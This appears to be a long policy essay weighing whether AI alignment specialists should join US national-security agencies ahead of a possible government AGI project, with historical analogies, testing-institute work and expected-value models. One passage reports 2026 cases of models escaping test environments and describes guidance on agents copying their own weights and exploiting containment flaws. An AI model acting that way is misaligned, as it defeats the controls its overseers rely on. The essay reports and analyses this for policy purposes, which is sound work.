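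Two documents aren't enough to show that security bodies make people talk this way, and the politics of the day may explain part of the difference. But an alignment specialist at the NSA would clearly find it easier to get a longer test approved by warning that an unreliable model might fail in a war with China than by warning that it might endanger humanity. That argument could secure extra weeks of testing, but repeating it in memo after memo could also persuade officials that the purpose of safety work is to beat China.

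That outcome isn't inevitable, because a policy justified by national interest can protect other countries too. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a government that makes AI developers limit what their models can do in biology. Even if it did so only to protect its own citizens, terrorists anywhere would have more trouble getting help from those models. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 largely out of self-interest, and the treaty banning them came later. A specialist may therefore make an agreement with China easier by getting officials to treat loss of control as a national danger, but will probably make one harder by getting them to treat China as the danger.

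Drawing researchers away from other work may matter more than any of these effects. If only a few hundred researchers in the world can do useful alignment work, moving 50 of them into classified jobs leaves noticeably fewer for everything else, including the technical side of international agreements. *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* (Kritski and Almeida, 2026) reports that American and Chinese officials returned to talks on AI in May 2026. Negotiators will need ways to check what is happening in a data center without learning its secrets, and few people can design them. Some of that work happens inside government, though, so an alignment specialist at an intelligence agency could help verify an agreement if the agency didn't assign them to something else.

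### The letter to Roosevelt

On August 2, 1939, Albert Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that research on nuclear chain reactions might lead to powerful bombs. Leo Szilard, who had pushed for the letter, feared that Germany would build one first. Einstein noted that Germany had stopped selling uranium and that German physicists were studying it, according to the Department of Energy's *August 2, 1939*. Roosevelt replied on October 19 that he had convened a board to investigate (*President Roosevelt's response to Dr. Einstein*, 1939). According to OSTI's *Einstein Letter*, the president didn't want to risk Hitler being the only leader with such bombs.

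In June 1942, German leaders decided against a crash program to build an atomic bomb. Their effort never came remotely close to producing one, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Allied investigators had good evidence of this by the end of 1944, but the Manhattan Project continued. Joseph Rotblat seems to have been the only scientist who left Los Alamos because the Germans had no bomb. By 1945, Leo Szilard feared an American bomb more than a German one. He drafted a petition to restrain its use, which President Truman probably never saw. Einstein came to regret his 1939 letter to President Roosevelt, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour* recounts.

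Nuclear weapons also outlasted the war. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, which summarizes a 2026 journal article that builds on Sears's work, offers an explanation. When nuclear weapons were new, people disagreed about whether they threatened humanity. By the time most people accepted that they did, governments had built their defenses around them, and giving them up had become hard. A government AGI project could outlast its original purpose in the same way, particularly if its models were already running military systems.

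It is less clear that the letter caused the bomb. The museum calls it vital, but Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that much would have changed without it. Roosevelt had already heard about nuclear fission from others, and by early 1941 the committee he created had failed to convince the government's scientific leaders that a bomb was worth building. The real push came later that year, with the British findings. Wellerstein has the better argument, because a committee that began with a $6,000 grant can't have accelerated the work very much. Fear of Germany mattered throughout, but many scientists felt it without Einstein's prompting.

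Einstein and Szilard are also poor stand-ins for people who take quiet jobs in government, so their letter is better read as a warning about advocacy. They asked President Roosevelt to act and then had little say in what he did. In late 1941 Vannevar Bush considered consulting Einstein on a technical problem but decided against it, partly because officials thought Einstein was politically unreliable.

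Daniel Ellsberg's early years at RAND are a closer match, because he held clearances and hoped to prevent a catastrophe. In 1958, secret estimates predicted that the Soviet Union would soon have several hundred long-range missiles, enough to destroy most American bombers on the ground. Ellsberg worked 70-hour weeks on the problem. In 1961, a new estimate put the Soviet total at four, while the United States had about 40. He concluded that fear of this imaginary "missile gap" had helped speed up the arms race.

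Access to secrets made Ellsberg more certain of a race that wasn't happening. An alignment specialist could make the same mistake after reading a classified estimate of Chinese AI that no outsider can check. But secret intelligence also corrected Ellsberg's error, so an agency with a good analyst of Chinese AI might correct a similar one sooner.

### Would China sabotage a project?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, argues that an American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would provoke attacks. Chinese leaders would have a strong reason to stop the project, because its success would put China at America's mercy, and if the builders lost control, China might be destroyed along with everyone else. China could also easily find a huge data center by satellite.

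Rival states could start by spying on the project's staff, then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model performed poorly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on its data center's cooling systems or nearby power plants, and finally use missiles. Burying the data center would make construction take three to five times as long and still wouldn't keep out hackers. Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think it already exists by default and could delay superintelligence.

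AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* makes a similar argument against racing. Anyone who tells Congress that superintelligence would give the United States a decisive military advantage is also telling Beijing that it must stop the project before it is complete.

This is a serious objection to a crash program, but Hendrycks and colleagues may overestimate how readily one nuclear power would attack another. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists past sabotage of nuclear programs in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea. Nazi Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons when the sabotage began, and North Korea, which may have had some, went on to build more. The Soviet Union mostly spied on the Manhattan Project and copied it. China would also have reason to fear a private lab that was about to build superintelligence, so avoiding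 a government project wouldn't remove the danger.

Moving alignment specialists into government jobs would do little to provoke rival countries further, though rivals do notice where scientists go. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov saw that leading American and British researchers had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He guessed that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet program. If 50 well-known alignment researchers stopped publishing in the same year, a Chinese analyst could draw a similar conclusion. The analyst would find it much harder to interpret five departures a year, or moves by specialists who kept publishing unclassified work.

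Sabotage also gives both sides a reason to want some openness. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* argues that such a standoff is stable only if each side can see enough of what the other is doing. A specialist inside a project who argued for inspections would be making the project safer, though its security officers would probably dislike it.

### Lending a project a good name

After the bombing of Japan, the American government included Einstein's letter in many early copies of the Smyth Report, its official account of the bomb program. Wellerstein regards this as a kind of self-justification. Einstein had done almost nothing to build the bomb, but the public thought of him as a genius and a pacifist, so potential critics would have to explain why they disagreed with him.

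A well-known alignment researcher could be useful to an AGI project in the same way, whatever they thought of it. Secret staff can't reassure the public, so this matters mainly for people who announce that they are joining or whom the project publicizes. But officials can tell the president and the congressional committees that oversee intelligence about a secret safety team. A senator with doubts about the next training run might stop asking questions after hearing that some of the best people in the field worked there.

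Talk of a race can also make dropping safety standards seem legitimate. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that comparisons to an arms race with China are helping to justify abandoning methods of risk analysis that date from the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. Those methods give a recruit a good precedent for taking safety engineering seriously while competing with a rival. The precedent is limited, though, because the engineers who developed them didn't have to persuade anyone that a nuclear explosion was dangerous.

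Gibbons is one of several writers who think nuclear comparisons are distorting AI policy. She finds the comparison useful for showing how dangerous it is to give one person enormous responsibility, whether a president or the head of a frontier lab. But a nuclear weapon does its damage when someone fires it, while a released model may do harm much later, when criminals or terrorists misuse it. Gibbons wants the government to have time and space to deal with these threats, so she isn't arguing that it should stay out. Her distinction does make a secret compound look like an odd solution, because guards can't do much about a model that millions of people already use.

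The Manhattan Project comparison may appeal to people partly because the story ends well for Americans. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Tooze (2026) argues that people reach for comforting historical analogies, such as a nuclear arms race that governments managed and the West won. Because the Manhattan Project worked, calling an AGI project by that name makes it easier to forget that the new project might fail, or might succeed at building something nobody can control.

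### Would it happen anyway?

American leaders didn't need AI safety specialists to tell them that they were in an AI race. In February 2025, Vice President J. D. Vance told a summit in Paris that he was there to discuss AI opportunity instead of AI safety. That same month, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the competition "Manhattan Project 2", and his department posted that AI was "the next Manhattan Project", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) describes the country as publicly committed to winning it. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the think tank CSIS, recommends that the Army help organize such a project.

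These people had their own reasons, including economic growth, military power and rivalry with China. CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* accuses the administration of using the Manhattan Project to make critics of the Genesis Mission look naive. In 2026 the NSA got its role in testing models and asked for pauses in cryptography research, without any organized effort to fill the agency with alignment specialists. The models' capabilities seem to have mattered much more.

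This is good evidence that the state can take more control without a placement effort, though it doesn't prove that such an effort would have no effect. The idea's history also suggests that a single good publicist can matter, since the Harris brothers credit Aschenbrenner with bringing it into the mainstream. He had worked on alignment at OpenAI, which gave his warnings some of their authority. A few hundred people reviewing test results would have far less influence on whether a project started, because they would mostly be carrying out other people's decisions.

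Defenders of placement also say that if safety specialists stay away, people who care less about safety will make the decisions. That is probably true of the jobs that involve testing models, but a safety specialist won't necessarily do better. One who adopts the agency's view of China after taking the job won't change the decision.

### Quiet jobs and public campaigns

Suppose a government project has a 15% chance of happening and would carry a 20% risk of catastrophe, and that well-placed specialists could cut that risk by a twentieth, to 19%. The table shows how high they could raise the project's probability before the harm outweighed the benefit.

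| Risk of catastrophe without a project | Highest acceptable chance of a project |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.8% |
| 10% | 16.7% |
| 15% | 18.8% |
| 19% or more | No limit |

If the risk without a project were 10%, for example, the two effects would cancel out once the specialists raised the chance of a project by 1.7 percentage points. If they cut the project's risk by only a hundredth, from 20% to 19.8%, an increase of just 0.3 points would be enough. Even a small increase in the chance of a project can therefore outweigh a modest improvement in its safety, though the risks here are invented and the calculation ignores what else the specialists might have done with their time.

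As a rough guess, placing 200 specialists quietly over several years would raise the chance of a project by about 0.2 percentage points. That increase would usually be acceptable, though only barely if the specialists achieved very little. A public campaign by respected safety researchers might raise the chance by two percentage points or more, because it would give politicians expert support for something many of them already want and would lead China to believe that a race was on. In most versions of this example, the campaign would do more harm than good. However, someone who believes that competing companies are at least as dangerous as a government project would have a coherent reason to campaign for one, and should defend that belief openly instead of calling the project inevitable.

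The complaint that safety experts make a project look respectable is harder to dismiss, even for low-profile jobs, because recruits can't control how their superiors describe them. But they can refuse to appear in publicity, put their objections in writing, and avoid claiming that China is racing toward AGI unless they have seen evidence of it, even if the claim would get a safety budget approved.

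## What is a national security AI career worth if no project comes?

If the chance of a government AGI project by the end of 2028 is about 15%, a specialist who joins an agency to prepare for one will probably spend those years on other work. For most people, whether the job is a good choice depends on the value of that work. Someone who would be happy testing models for the government even without a project risks little by joining early. But if the agency would use a specialist's skills badly, or the specialist would lose touch with their field, joining makes sense only if a project is much more likely or they have a very good chance of being in the right office when it starts.

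### The work that exists anyway

Testing models is the government's most established AI safety work. On July 16, 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it planned to let anyone download by July 27. On July 23, the American and British testing institutes, CAISI and UK AISI, published their results in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test was a 32-step simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the most capable American models averaged step 28.5. The institutes also tested Kimi K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It never ran its own code on the target, which the best models did about half the time.

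The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is little evidence of how the model would do against well-protected companies. But officials learned within a week that the model could break into a small, weakly defended network and that its safeguards wouldn't stop it from trying. They learned this before Moonshot was due to release a version it could never recall.

CAISI, the American institute, also tests whether models help with biological and chemical weapons. It found that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than American models did. In October, Scale AI published 600 chemistry questions developed with CAISI, on a subject the government chose. Each question could serve a good or a bad purpose. Scale tried them on about 30 models, which were generally right about half the time. Its research lead was most surprised that models usually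 answered even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). CAISI is also working on how to measure "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what a person could already do. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invites comments on its draft guidance until February 22, 2027.

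People outside government do similar work. In April 2026, the nonprofit SecureBio spent a week testing two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the biological filters turned off. It reported publicly that the model outscored every human expert on its tests of biological knowledge. A specialist choosing between SecureBio and CAISI should therefore count only what the government job adds, such as access to classified information about real weapons programs.

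The military buys and tests AI on a much larger scale. The Pentagon had reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, even before it signed agreements with eight AI companies in May 2026. Its strategy for the year puts speed first, but *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reported that the office overseeing responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorized posts. Heidy Khlaaf, an AI safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon had also halved its operational testing office, and that proper risk assessments take much longer than the department had allowed for four contracts with AI developers.

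Seven empty posts could be an excellent opportunity, because a recruit would do work that nobody else is doing. The vacancies could also mean that the department's leaders don't much want the work done. An applicant could find out by asking whether the office has ever stopped a purchase.

Chip export controls also need people who understand how models work. In April 2025 the Commerce Department told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia had designed the H20 to stay under earlier limits on computing speed, but the chip's fast memory made it good at running trained models. Officials had to understand why memory mattered to see the gap in their rules. A political deal had reversed this technical work by August, when the administration agreed to grant licenses in return for 15% of the sales revenue.

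Some of the government's work on incidents is very close to alignment. In October 2026, after several companies' models had escaped from test environments, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling such cases. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines a control incident as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and breaks the limits its operator set. Cases in which an attacker tricked the agent don't count. The agencies advise developers to watch for ways an agent could copy its own weights, and to expect that agents will find and exploit mistakes in their containment.

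They also warn against relying only on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Earlier that month, the president of METR, which evaluates frontier models, had told Congress that companies were relying almost entirely on such monitors, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). An alignment specialist at the NSA or CAISI could have helped write this guidance even with no AGI project planned, though companies are free to ignore it.

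The definition of an incident could also matter in the talks with China that resumed in May 2026. If the two governments ever promise to tell each other about dangerous accidents, they will have to agree whether a hijacked agent counts. Few jobs involve these talks directly, but a specialist who had investigated real incidents would be a useful adviser.

### What the job costs

Many government researchers can't publish their best work. Officials reportedly banned CAISI from publishing its test results in June 2026, but the ban was at most partial. NIST lists assessments of three Chinese models released between June and August, but no new ones devoted to an American model. Khanna complained that the center had stopped reporting how Chinese models manipulate content. A CAISI employee could therefore show a future employer a careful study of Kimi K3, but perhaps not a study of Anthropic's latest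 model, even though the second might be better evidence of skill in alignment. At the NSA even the benchmarks are secret, and Breaking Defense notes that a developer may never learn how its own model scored.

Skills also go out of date faster in some offices than in others. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, but CISA, the agency that helps defend civilian networks, did not, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026). Federal customers got OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in August, a month after their public release, DiMolfetta reported. Since lab employees use new models months before the public does, a researcher in an ordinary federal office could fall far behind former colleagues. A CAISI tester who receives unreleased models with their safeguards removed is much less likely to fall behind, although people learn less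 from testing a model than from training one.

The top salary on the general federal pay scale was $195,200 in 2025, though some agencies can pay specialists more. A researcher who takes a government job at $180,000 a year instead of a lab job at $400,000 gives up $1.1 million over five years, before taxes and not counting company shares. If they would have donated much of that money to safety research, those donations are part of the lab job's value.

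Political turnover can undo a job that is otherwise going well. In February 2025, after reports of planned layoffs at NIST, the head of the Center for AI Policy warned in Fortune that the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. A Lawfare article called cuts at the AI Safety Institute less surprising than cuts elsewhere at NIST, because the Biden administration had created the institute for its own approach to AI. In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute CAISI, complaining that national security had been used to justify "censorship and regulations," according to The Daily Signal.

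The Pentagon's main AI office has been just as unsettled. It absorbed several older groups in 2022 and later moved under the department's chief technology officer, and its mission changed several times, according to an article republished by George Washington University. Senior allies leave too. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that by June 2026 David Sacks had stepped back from daily work at the White House and Sriram Krishnan, another architect of its AI policy, was preparing to leave.

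The work has lasted better than the offices and their leaders. The American and British institutes tested models together under President Biden and were doing so again in 2026. A specialist who can design a good cyber test therefore has a more secure career than one whose job depends on a particular administration's view of AI risk.

### Where people go afterwards

AI companies pay well for some kinds of government experience. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) cites figures from the workforce data company Revelio Labs showing that most of these companies' counterintelligence jobs, which involve protecting secrets from spies, pay between $200,000 and $500,000. Anthropic hired nine people for such work in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 33 in roughly the first ten months of 2026. OpenAI hired nine in 2025 and 22 in 2026, and Nvidia hired 16 in 2026. A former Secret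 Service agent told Reuters that there were too few experienced people to meet the demand.

We can infer little about alignment specialists from these figures. The companies wanted people who could catch spies, and someone who had spent four years reviewing model tests at the NSA would be an unusual candidate for those jobs. Revelio also counted people by the work they were hired to do, so some of them may never have worked for an intelligence agency.

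A few former officials moved to more relevant jobs. Elizabeth Kelly, who had left the AI Safety Institute, and Tarun Chhabra, who had coordinated technology policy at the National Security Council, both joined Anthropic in 2025. Both had been senior enough that the labs already knew them. A mid-level official might do better at a nonprofit such as Apollo Research, which offered its national security specialist a salary close to a senior civil servant's.

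Good jobs at the labs make government service less risky for specialists, but they also make specialists less likely to still be in government when a project starts. An official who hopes to join a lab may also be reluctant to criticize it. Federal law limits this problem by requiring officials to withdraw from matters that affect a company they are negotiating with for a job. It also permanently bars them from representing anyone else before the government on a specific matter, such as a contract, in which they played a substantial part.

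### When does early placement win?

A simple model can combine these considerations. It needs five numbers, and the last three use the same arbitrary scale:

- *p* is the chance that a government AGI project comes.
- *r* is the chance that the specialist is in a relevant post when it starts.
- *D* is the value of being in that post.
- *b* is the value of ordinary government work if no project comes.
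- *c* is the value of the best other job.

The government job is worth *rD* on average if a project comes and *b* if it doesn't, so its expected value is *prD* + (1 − *p*)*b*. It beats the other job if that sum is greater than *c*. Rearranging gives the condition

*p* > (*c* − *b*) / (*rD* − *b*),

provided that *rD* is larger than *b*.

Suppose that *b* is 4, *c* is 6 and *D* is 50. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured any of them. If *r* is 0.2, then *rD* is 10 and the project must be at least 33% likely, because (6 − 4) / (10 − 4) is a third. If *r* is 0.4, the threshold falls to 12.5%. If *r* is 0.1, the threshold is 200%, so even a certain project would not be enough.

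Small changes in *r* therefore matter a lot, and most people probably overestimate it. Suppose a recruit has a 60% chance of still being in government when the project starts, a 50% chance of being in an agency that helps run it, and a 60% chance of admission to its compartment. Multiplying these gives an *r* of 0.18 and a threshold of 40%. For a 15% chance of a project to meet the threshold, *r* would have to be about 0.35. That might be realistic for someone whom the likely leaders of a project already trust, but not for a typical new recruit. Over a longer period, a project is more likely to start, but the specialist is also more likely to have left.

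The formula assigns no value to the work of someone in the wrong post if a project comes, even if they spent three years catching dangerous models. If their ordinary work instead keeps its full value in every case, the threshold becomes (*c* − *b*)/*rD*, which is 40% when *r* is 0.1, 20% when it is 0.2 and 10% when it is 0.4.

It is also too generous to the government job because it assumes the other job is equally valuable whether or not a project comes. A safety researcher at a frontier lab might become much more important if the government took over the lab's training. If a project raised the value of the lab job from 6 to 10, the original threshold would rise from 12.5% to about 17% when *r* is 0.4, and when *r* is 0.2 the government job would not be the better choice, however likely a project was.

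*D* should also include only the good the specialist would do beyond what whoever would otherwise hold the post would do. If that person would do half as much good as the specialist, *D* falls from 50 to 25, which has the same effect on the threshold as halving *r*.

### Adding the risk of hastening a project

Joining an agency could also make a harmful project slightly more likely. Let *h* be the increase in its probability that one recruit causes, and *H* the harm of having a project instead of not having one. The expected cost is *hH*, and the threshold becomes

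*p* > (*c* − *b* + *hH*) / (*rD* − *b*).

If quietly placing 200 specialists raises the chance of a project by 0.2 percentage points, each recruit raises it by one in 100,000. To put the harm on the same scale, suppose that 40 of the 200 end up in relevant posts and are worth 50 points each, or 2,000 in total. If together they reduce the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point, and having a project raises that risk by ten percentage points, then *H* is 20,000 and *hH* is 0.2.

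The table shows how likely a project must be for the government job to be the better choice. The last column is for someone who does ten times as much to hasten a project, perhaps a famous researcher who publicly endorses one when taking the job.

| Chance of being in a relevant post | No hastening | Cost of 0.2 | Cost of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Never wins | Never wins | Never wins |
| 0.2 | 33% | 37% | 67% |
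| 0.3 | 18% | 20% | 36% |
| 0.4 | 12.5% | 14% | 25% |

For a quiet recruit, the hastening effect matters much less than the chance of ending up in the right post. But these results depend on *H*, which should be larger for someone who thinks a government project would be far more dangerous than competing companies. If someone thinks a project would be safer than the alternative, *H* is negative, which lowers the threshold.

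### Who should join whatever the forecast?

If *b* is at least as large as *c*, the specialist doesn't need a project to justify the government job. Suppose both are 6 and *r* is 0.2. The job is then worth 6 if no project comes and an average of 10 if one does, so it is at least as good as the alternative however unlikely a project is. People who disagree about the chance of a project can therefore still agree about the job. This also requires *rD* to be at least as large as *c*, and a job that only just matches the alternative would be worse than it after subtracting any hastening cost.

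People who are better at testing, security or policy than at alignment research are the most likely to meet this condition. They might do more good at CAISI, measuring what models can do, than as an average member of a lab's safety team. A talented alignment researcher with an offer from a lab usually has a higher *c*, while someone who can't find a good safety job elsewhere has a lower one.

The choice of office matters as much as the person's talents. The same person could have a *b* of 7 in a CAISI post with early access to models and a *b* of 2 in an office whose reports nobody reads. Taking the second job because the agency is more secret would be a mistake unless that agency raises *r* enough to make up the difference.

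### When the government has partial control

In the model, a project either comes or doesn't, but by 2026 the government already had some control over frontier AI models. In June it forced Anthropic to disable a powerful new model, a step Sy and Hudgins called unprecedented. So even without a merged project, the government was already making important decisions that an alignment specialist might influence.

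To include such cases, *p* could stand for the chance that the government has substantial influence over the labs, which might be 90%. More posts would then be relevant, so *r* might rise to 0.5. But persuading an agency to test a model properly is worth less than helping decide whether a superintelligence project continues, so *D* might be only 15. With *b* still at 4, the government job would be worth about 7.2, compared with 6 for the other job.

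That result is fragile because partial control also makes lab jobs more valuable. Officials need someone inside the company to explain strange test results. If this raised *c* from 6 to 8, the lab job would again be the better choice.

Partial control also changes which agencies are worth joining. Commerce Secretary Lutnick signed the letter that led to the takedown of Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, Axios reported. His department also houses CAISI and runs chip export controls. A specialist who expects more such interventions, and no merged project, has at least as much reason to work at Commerce as at the NSA. Many Commerce jobs also require less secrecy.
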